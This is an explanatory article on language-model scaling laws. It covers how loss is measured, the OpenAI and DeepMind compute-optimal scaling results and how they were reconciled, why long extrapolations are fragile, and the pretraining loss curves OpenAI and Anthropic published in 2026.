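# Whether scaling laws for AI capability will keep yielding gains, and what limits data efficiency

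## What a scaling law is, and the three questions asked about it

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the computing power used to train it. The best-known ones describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published several in 2020. Their models' error fell smoothly as each of the three inputs grew by many orders of magnitude.

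Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked for progress in new designs. They thought the idea that scale alone might produce broad ability was simplistic, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI then increased its training computation about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each increase brought a visible gain. People now disagree about whether this strategy still brings worthwhile gains. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "scaling still works" can mean at least three different things.

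### Measuring a language model's error

A language model processes text as tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters. During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ord puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

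The loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, starting from "I", produces the following made-up probabilities:

| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
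|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The last column adds up to 9.210, and dividing by the three tokens gives a loss of 3.070. "Chocolate", to which the model assigned a probability of 1 in 100, accounts for half the total. A token assigned a probability of 1 would have added nothing.

A better model that gives each of these three tokens twice the probability has a loss of 2.377, which is lower by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling the probabilities lowers the loss by 0.693 whatever its starting value. When a developer's published curve falls by 0.1, the model is giving the right token about 10% more probability than before, on a geometric average.

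Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the number e raised to the loss. The first model's perplexity was about 21.5, so it was as unsure as if it were choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this kind of training in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model can mostly predict takes little space to store, since you only need to record where the predictions are wrong.

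No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "Plenty of people", for example, could continue in many ways. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the model's reducible error.

The loss also depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens. If a different scheme split "chocolate" into two tokens, and the logs still summed to 9.210, the average over four tokens would be 2.303. The loss would be much lower even though the model had not improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), gives this as one reason why losses from different families of models are hard to compare. Comparisons are safest when the models are tested on the same text, split in the same way, and that text was not in any of their training data.

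### Steady progress and diminishing returns

When researchers plot loss against model size, data or compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, such a line is the mark of a power law: multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In symbols, the error equals *k* × *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the compute, *k* is a constant and the exponent *a* sets how fast the error falls. (The full formula has terms for model size and data as well.)

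The table below follows an invented power law in which each tenfold rise in compute cuts the reducible error by 20%.

| Compute | Reducible error | Error removed by this step | Extra compute for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 0.128 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 9,000 |

The same curve correctly supports both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. An optimist can point to the second column, where every tenfold increase in compute, including the last, removes a fifth of the remaining error. The last two columns support the pessimist, because each step uses ten times as much extra compute as the one before and removes less error. Per unit of extra compute, the final step removes about a two-thousandth as much error as the first.

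Real curves have been flatter than this one. In OpenAI's 2020 results, the exponent for compute was about 0.05, so a tenfold rise in compute cut the loss by only about 11%. Ord calculates that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, meant doubling the compute twenty times, a factor of about a million. These figures apply the power law to the whole loss, without setting aside an irreducible part. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he added that the next halving would take another factor of a million, and that it is "probably" game over at the one after that. He also warns against judging the trend by how steep the lines look in the famous charts. The horizontal axes span many orders of magnitude and the vertical axes only about half of one, and they are scaled so that each line runs from corner to corner, so the apparent steepness carries no information.

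A power law with a small exponent has diminishing returns built in, and this was already true in 2020, when the enthusiasm for scaling began. The short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* therefore reserves the phrase for new models doing worse than the known power laws predict. When a writer claims that scaling has hit diminishing returns, it matters which meaning the writer intends, because only the second would be news, and it needs evidence.

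Scaling laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns, which is how Lu (2026) describes their ordinary usefulness in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*. Developers use them to design a large training run by extrapolating from small ones. The word "law" slightly overstates their reliability, though. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of this research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), found that studies differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and how they do the fitting. Any of these choices can change the curve and the advice that follows from it.

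Ord judges the laws more harshly, as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is measured as one divided by the loss, as he does, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem that scales this way tractable. The arithmetic is right, but how bad this is depends on how much a given fall in loss is worth, which can't be read from the curve. Ord accepts this, writing that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measure does.

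### Three uses of compute, two kinds of efficiency

The loss in these laws comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 work and now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, says that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss does not depend on anything learned in this stage.

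Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to produce an answer. A user or developer can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it generate many separate solutions to one problem, a method the lecture notes *Scaling Laws* call repeated sampling.

A company can spend money on any of the three, and a headline about "scaling" may refer to any of them. A model can therefore get much better at its work while its pretraining loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz likes the loss as a measure but says it is "missing at least half the picture".

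Better training methods can also lower the loss. A method's algorithmic efficiency is higher the less compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. If researchers triple it, a run with 100 units of compute in the table above reaches the loss that used to require 300. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives such gains limited credit because they lower the constant in front of the power law but leave the exponent unchanged, so the next proportional reduction in loss still requires the same multiple of compute. That is fair for a single improvement, but a threefold gain every year would be equivalent to a tenfold rise in compute about every two years, for as long as researchers kept finding new ones. Lu accordingly treats efficiency, along with the exponent, as part of what determines the practical burden of scaling.

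Data efficiency, as distinct from compute efficiency, is how little data a learning method needs to reach a given level of performance. The two can conflict. Training on a fixed collection of text for four epochs (full passes through the data) instead of one may get more out of the same text, but it quadruples the arithmetic. A shortcut that halves the arithmetic for each token saves compute but leaves the developer needing as much text as before. While text was plentiful and chips were scarce, developers could focus mostly on compute. Data efficiency matters more once a developer has used most of the good text available, or works in a field such as robotics, where data has always been scarce. Ord takes the human mind as evidence that far better data efficiency is possible, since people become generally intelligent without reading an internet's worth of text.

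### Three separate questions

Ord has proposed a distinction that removes much of the confusion. He separates three questions that people tend to run together:

1. **Does the fitted relation between inputs and loss still hold?** To find out, a developer trains a larger model, measures its loss on fresh text of the same kind, and checks whether the result lands on the curve.
2. **Are the inputs still growing?** This is about how much more compute and data go into leading models each year, and so about money, chips, electricity and the supply of text.
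3. **What is each further step worth in practice?** If a developer multiplies pretraining compute by ten and the loss falls exactly as the curve predicts, users may find the new model far more useful, or may barely notice.

A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another without contradiction. Someone might trust the curve and still expect progress from scaling to stall, because each step costs ten times as much as the last and at some point nobody will be able to pay for it or find enough text. Or funding could continue and the loss could fall as predicted, but the model might only get better at predicting the wording of forum comments, which few customers need. Conversely, Ord allows that revenue may rise so quickly with a model's quality that financial returns increase even as returns in loss diminish steeply. Whether this happens is a separate economic question. And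 if new models did start to fall short of the curve, gains from RL could still more than make up the shortfall.

Ord held one of these mixed positions in early 2026. He thought that yearly growth in pretraining compute had slowed. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, he called himself neutral on whether the official laws would continue to hold. But he thought that adding more chips to pretraining was becoming less effective as a way to get more useful systems, and that the same would soon begin to happen with RL and inference. He guessed that scaling's contribution to AI progress would roughly halve, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onward rather than in 2026. He did not rule out that some new way of using compute would take over.

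Later that year OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Ord, as Mowshowitz reports, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Even if the acceleration is real, it does not answer any of the three questions by itself, because OpenAI plotted loss against the date, and a faster fall over time could come from more compute, better methods or better data. Ord's doubts were specifically about adding more chips, so the acceleration does not necessarily refute them. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would still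 like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

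## How model size, data and compute set prediction error

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The choice affects the loss, so a curve of loss against compute alone holds only if the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. OpenAI researchers published advice on this split in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published conflicting advice in 2022. Researchers worked out the reasons for the disagreement two years later.

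### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute (*C*) depends almost entirely on the number of parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*):

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the factor of 6 by counting the operations needed to train on a single token. To predict what comes next, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

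The rule leaves out some arithmetic, mainly the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count ranged from 1% below the rule's estimate to 10% above it. The rule is close enough for most purposes, and it implies that doubling a model's size at a fixed budget halves the text it can train on.

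### The formula and its terms

The DeepMind paper is usually called the Chinchilla paper, after a model its authors trained to test their conclusions. It also contains the formula that most later studies start from:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *L* is the loss, and researchers choose the constants *E*, *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* to match the results of training runs.

- *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have.
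- *A*/*N*^*a* is the penalty for limited size. A model with *N* parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the penalty for limited training, because the model has seen only a sample of text and has taken only so many steps to learn from it.

The terms are added together, so more of one input can't remove the error caused by a shortage of the other. If a developer holds the model size fixed and keeps adding training text, the last term approaches zero and the loss approaches *E* + *A*/*N*^*a*.

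For a given compute budget *C*, *D* equals *C*/(6*N*), so the best split is at the model size *N* that gives the lowest loss. At that size, *a* times the size penalty equals *b* times the data penalty, and shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer helps. The best model size therefore grows as *C*^(*b*/(*a*+*b*)) and the best amount of text as *C*^(*a*/(*a*+*b*)). If *a* and *b* are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, so with 100 times the compute, the best model has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the text.

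The exponent for model size, *b*/(*a*+*b*), is what the two groups disagreed about. OpenAI's answer was 0.73, and DeepMind's was about 0.5.

### OpenAI's experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. The training sets contained 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in all. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps and then declined to zero by the end of the run. To see what less compute could achieve, the researchers used the loss partway through a run.

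"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that loss depended much more on a network's size than on its shape. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, reduced the loss by about 5%. The paper also suggested that model size may matter more than the amount of data, since a tenfold larger compute budget called for a model about 5.4 times as large but less than twice as much text.

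Other developers followed this advice. By early 2022, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly the same amount of text as GPT-3.

OpenAI's formulas had no *E*, but Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, and they calculated where their laws would contradict each other. Beyond some compute budget, compute-efficient training would use so little text that the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated this budget at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about two-thirds of that compute.

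### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They gave each run a learning-rate schedule that matched its length. Then they estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted, at each of 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as *C*^0.50.
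2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, and the researchers fitted a parabola to find its bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted the formula above to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

All three results implied that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The first two also led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

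By this estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

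The comparison was imperfect because the team had also switched to a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). A smaller test controlled more tightly for such differences. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's law put the best model size at about 4.7 billion parameters, and DeepMind's put it at about 2.9 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

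### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the fixed learning-rate schedule. Partway through a 131-billion-token run, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is higher than the same model would reach if its schedule ended there. Using these intermediate losses therefore makes short training runs look less effective than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that this changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

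Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, put the explanation to the test with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced OpenAI's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time. These are their exponents for the best model size on one of two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
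| + count the arithmetic of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| + shorten the initial rise in learning rate for small models | 0.60 |
| + match the learning rate's decline to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline at all | 0.50 |

(The first row is above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw fit gave 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then adjusted it for having trained small models in overly large batches.)

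The decline in the learning rate, which DeepMind suspected was the cause, accounts for only 0.03 of the gap, and the last row matches DeepMind's answer without any decline. The initial rise in the learning rate mattered more. OpenAI's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was at least as long as the entire ideal training run for the smallest models. Those models had to train on extra text to get past it, so the best amount of text seemed larger than it was at small budgets and therefore seemed to grow more slowly as budgets increased.

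The largest single correction was to how Kaplan and colleagues counted model size and compute. They left out the embeddings and the last layer because their curves looked cleaner without them. The embeddings are a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers the network can work with. The last layer does the reverse, producing a probability for every token, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest ones Porian and colleagues studied, it left out about 90% of the arithmetic.

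Leaving the embedding table out of a model's size distorts the exponent. Suppose a developer makes a small model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text. Compute rises 100-fold, so the true exponent is 0.5. But the embedding table grows more slowly than the rest of the model, so the rest might have grown 20-fold. Someone who counts only that part would calculate that size rose 20-fold and compute 200-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.57.

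Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that this effect can explain most of the gap with OpenAI's adjusted figure. They took DeepMind's formula, left out the embeddings and simulated 20 models in OpenAI's size range, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

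The two explanations differ on how much each cause mattered, but both support DeepMind's split, and the declining learning rate plays little part in either. Porian and colleagues' largest model had only 901 million parameters, so they didn't confirm the result at commercial scale. Still, the mistakes they found have less effect as models grow. OpenAI's laws described its small models well, but problems arose when developers extended them to much larger ones.

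Pearce and Song also compared exponents for the loss itself. OpenAI's compute exponent was about 0.05. With *E* subtracted, DeepMind's results imply an exponent between 0.155 and 0.178, so each tenfold rise in compute removes 30% to 34% of the reducible loss. The two figures can describe the same models, because Pearce and Song got 0.066 to 0.069 when they fitted simulated DeepMind data in OpenAI's way, without *E* and at small scale.

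Including *E* changes forecasts far along the curve. The reducible part of the loss falls faster than the whole loss would without *E*, but no amount of spending can bring the loss below *E*. Without that floor, enough spending could keep halving the loss.

### A worked example, with a correction

DeepMind published the constants *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding *E* gives a loss of 1.94.

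If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of the square root of 10, about 3.16. The model then has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper, where each dot's position showed a model's size and compute and the dot's colour showed the loss. They refitted the formula to 240 of these runs and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

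There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller value met its stopping condition. DeepMind's authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's third method gave an implausibly narrow range for the size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

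Here is the example with both sets of constants (the sums can be off by 0.001 because of rounding):

| | Published, Chinchilla | Published, 10× compute | Corrected, Chinchilla | Corrected, 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Loss | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.974 | 1.921 |

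The two forecasts for Chinchilla differ by only 2%. But from the first to the second, the predicted gain from ten times the compute drops from 0.072 to 0.053, about a quarter less, and the maximum possible gain from further scaling drops from 0.247 to 0.157.

With the published constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 takes about 220 times Chinchilla's compute, if model size and training text grow equally. With the corrected constants it is impossible, because 1.80 is below the floor, *E*. That conclusion is uncertain, because the corrected *E* has a standard error of 0.03.

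The correction resolves an inconsistency in DeepMind's results. At the best split, *a* times the size penalty should equal *b* times the data penalty. With the published constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which would mean that the model was trained on too little text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind used 20. With the corrected constants, both products are about 0.028, and the formula agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. The correction therefore supports DeepMind's basic advice but makes the forecast of future gains less optimistic.

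### Why long extrapolations are fragile

The five constants can partly compensate for one another. A higher floor with steeper penalties produces nearly the same losses as a lower floor with gentler ones over the range researchers have tested. The corrected *B* is five times the published one, and its standard error is more than 60% of its value, yet both fits predict a loss close to Chinchilla's. The floor, *E*, is especially hard to estimate because researchers have to infer it from how the curve bends. When Besiroglu and colleagues included five unusual runs they had excluded, their estimate of *E* rose from 1.82 to 1.89.

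In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the scaling-law formula in the standard way to four sets of training runs from earlier studies, including DeepMind's and those for Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well, and compared the resulting forecasts at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Under the most pessimistic curve, reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the set of runs.

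Part of that spread arises because the standard fitting method often misses the best constants. But on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Those two were the extremes among good fits, so the typical error should be smaller.

The factors are so large partly because the curve is so flat. With the corrected constants, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.05. An error of 0.05 in the predicted loss is less than 3% of the loss, but it corresponds to a tenfold error in compute. The same curve can therefore predict the loss for a given compute budget almost correctly and still be badly wrong about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

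Forecasts also depend on which range of the data is fitted. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their line of best results curved slightly on logarithmic axes. Separate fits to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the points gave different forecasts, and the curve suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than forecast. They left this question for future work. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that, at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Hoffmann and colleagues' runs are consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues discuss similar disagreements over this ratio among other studies.

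Mistakes in the split between model size and data waste little compute. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that DeepMind's parabola method is biased even when the data contain no noise, because the loss curve isn't exactly a parabola. They repeated Meta's analysis for Llama 3 and concluded that the method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. That error would waste only 6.5% of the training budget, about $1.4 million by their estimate. The waste is small because, near the bottom of the curve, a model that is somewhat too small reaches almost the same loss as the ideal one. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute.

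Short extrapolations have also worked. Porian and colleagues used their law to choose the size and settings of a model trained with about three times the compute of their largest earlier runs, and its loss matched the predicted trend. Developers who increase compute in modest steps and refit the curve each time face much less uncertainty than someone forecasting several model generations ahead.

A different formula might extrapolate better. DeepMind's assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, which may not be true. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with OpenAI's way of linking the penalties for small models and limited data. In one comparison, when both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the new formula's error on the most distant runs was about a sixth of DeepMind's. When both were fitted to the full set,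 their errors were almost equal. The new formula may therefore help most when there are few runs to fit, but forecasting far beyond those runs is still a problem.

### What the formula leaves out

The constants describe one way of training on one kind of text. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer for their small models, the loss fell by as much as 0.5 with no change in the model, the text or the compute. A better network design or optimizer can likewise change any of the five constants except *E*, the floor set by the text itself. A forecast from old constants therefore applies only if developers scale up the same method and change nothing else. Kaplan and colleagues also admitted in 2020 that there was no solid theory from which to derive the constants. Without one, it's hard to know in advance when a fitted law will fail.

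*D* counts tokens regardless of their content. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on computer code, the exponent for model size was 0.53, compared with 0.50 on a set of web pages. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that cleaner text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues saw a much smaller difference on one of the same datasets, and suspect that DeepSeek had trained on some of the text more than once. Repetition would matter because the formula counts repeated tokens as new. Czech and colleagues list extensions by other researchers that add terms for repeated text, data quality and numerical precision, among other things.

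The cost of using the model is also missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Under the corrected constants, a model half of Chinchilla's size can match its loss with 2.6 times as much text, which takes about 30% more training compute. The smaller model then uses half as much arithmetic for every token it produces. Many developers make this trade and train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

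The formula predicts only loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide apparent qualitative changes in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss difference of only about 0.026 between Gopher and Chinchilla, but their MMLU scores differed by almost eight percentage points.

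## What the laboratories' loss curves show, and how much better methods contribute

DeepMind fitted its formula to models that are small by current standards, and for years the leading companies rarely published the losses of their larger models. Outsiders had to judge from finished products whether more pretraining still helped, and in 2024 and 2025 many concluded that it didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses in November and December 2026. OpenAI's figures show that its pretraining progress did nearly stop for more than two years, then sped up sharply.

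### GPT-4.5 and the belief in a plateau

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion, its largest model yet, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, the standard model at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the release that GPT-4.5 would not top the benchmarks. OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers that July.

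In the same months, OpenAI was also quickly improving its reasoning models, which it trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o3, did much better than GPT-4.5 on benchmarks even though its base model (the model after pretraining) was worse at predicting text. Many people concluded that pretraining would bring no more progress and that RL had replaced it. Raschka disagreed, and had been saying since 2025 that pretraining was still advancing but was too "boring" to get attention.

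According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. Models trained on much of the internet have often seen the questions in public benchmarks, or close variants of them, so a higher score can come from memorization. OpenAI had used the same kind of test on GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted that model's final loss on its code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

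GPT-4.5 was a clear improvement by this measure. Its loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on both companies' figures. The difference of 0.028 means GPT-4.5 gave the right token almost 3% more probability.

DeepMind's formula, with the corrected constants, predicts that loss will fall by about 0.028 when a developer uses ten times GPT-4's training compute, which is close to the fall in OpenAI's chart. The match is partly luck, because DeepMind used different text and older methods, and OpenAI's chart doesn't give the compute behind each model. Still, a fall of a few hundredths is about what a tenfold increase should bring at this scale. The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was therefore poor evidence that the scaling law had broken. It was better evidence that people saw little value in a normal reduction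 in loss, given the model's price and how it compared with o3.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published a chart of the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on 22 November 2026. He wanted AI companies to have a shared measure for deciding when to slow down, and he wrote that this was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood. The first two values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心.

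| Base model of | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham excluded the internal model and fitted two straight lines to the remaining losses, joined at the date that gave the best fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few points, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

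The first of the two lines averages over periods in which the loss fell at very different rates. It fell by 0.08 within about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Mowshowitz points out that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly better pretraining, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. People who said that pretraining had stalled were therefore right, at least about OpenAI, but they were wrong to assume that it had stalled because bigger or better runs no longer worked.

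By Mowshowitz's reading, part of the fall in the second line only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026, but GPT-5.5 only got back to about the level of GPT-4.5, which had been too expensive to keep on offer. If you count only new records, the loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by nearly 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is still a fourfold acceleration, at the bottom of METR's range.

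### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded "in kind" on 4 December with losses going back to Anthropic's first Claude model. These are the values that 机器之心 lists:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
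| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but they don't show which company is ahead. The two sets can't be directly comparable, because that would mean Claude 1, a chatbot from early 2023, gave the right token an average probability of 73%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, only 47%. The companies tested their models on different text and split it into tokens differently. A loss can also be an average per character or per byte instead of per token. If OpenAI's tokens averaged three characters, for example, its loss of 0.761 per token would be about 0.25 per character, close to Anthropic's range, with no change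 in the model.

For the same reasons, a fall of 0.02 on one company's chart doesn't equal a fall of 0.02 on the other's. You can compare the timing, which differs more between the two charts than the headlines suggested. Among Anthropic's released models, the loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.016 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. This looks like slower progress in 2024 and 2025 followed by a return to roughly the earlier pace, whereas 机器之心 describes the curve as turning steeply downward in 2026.

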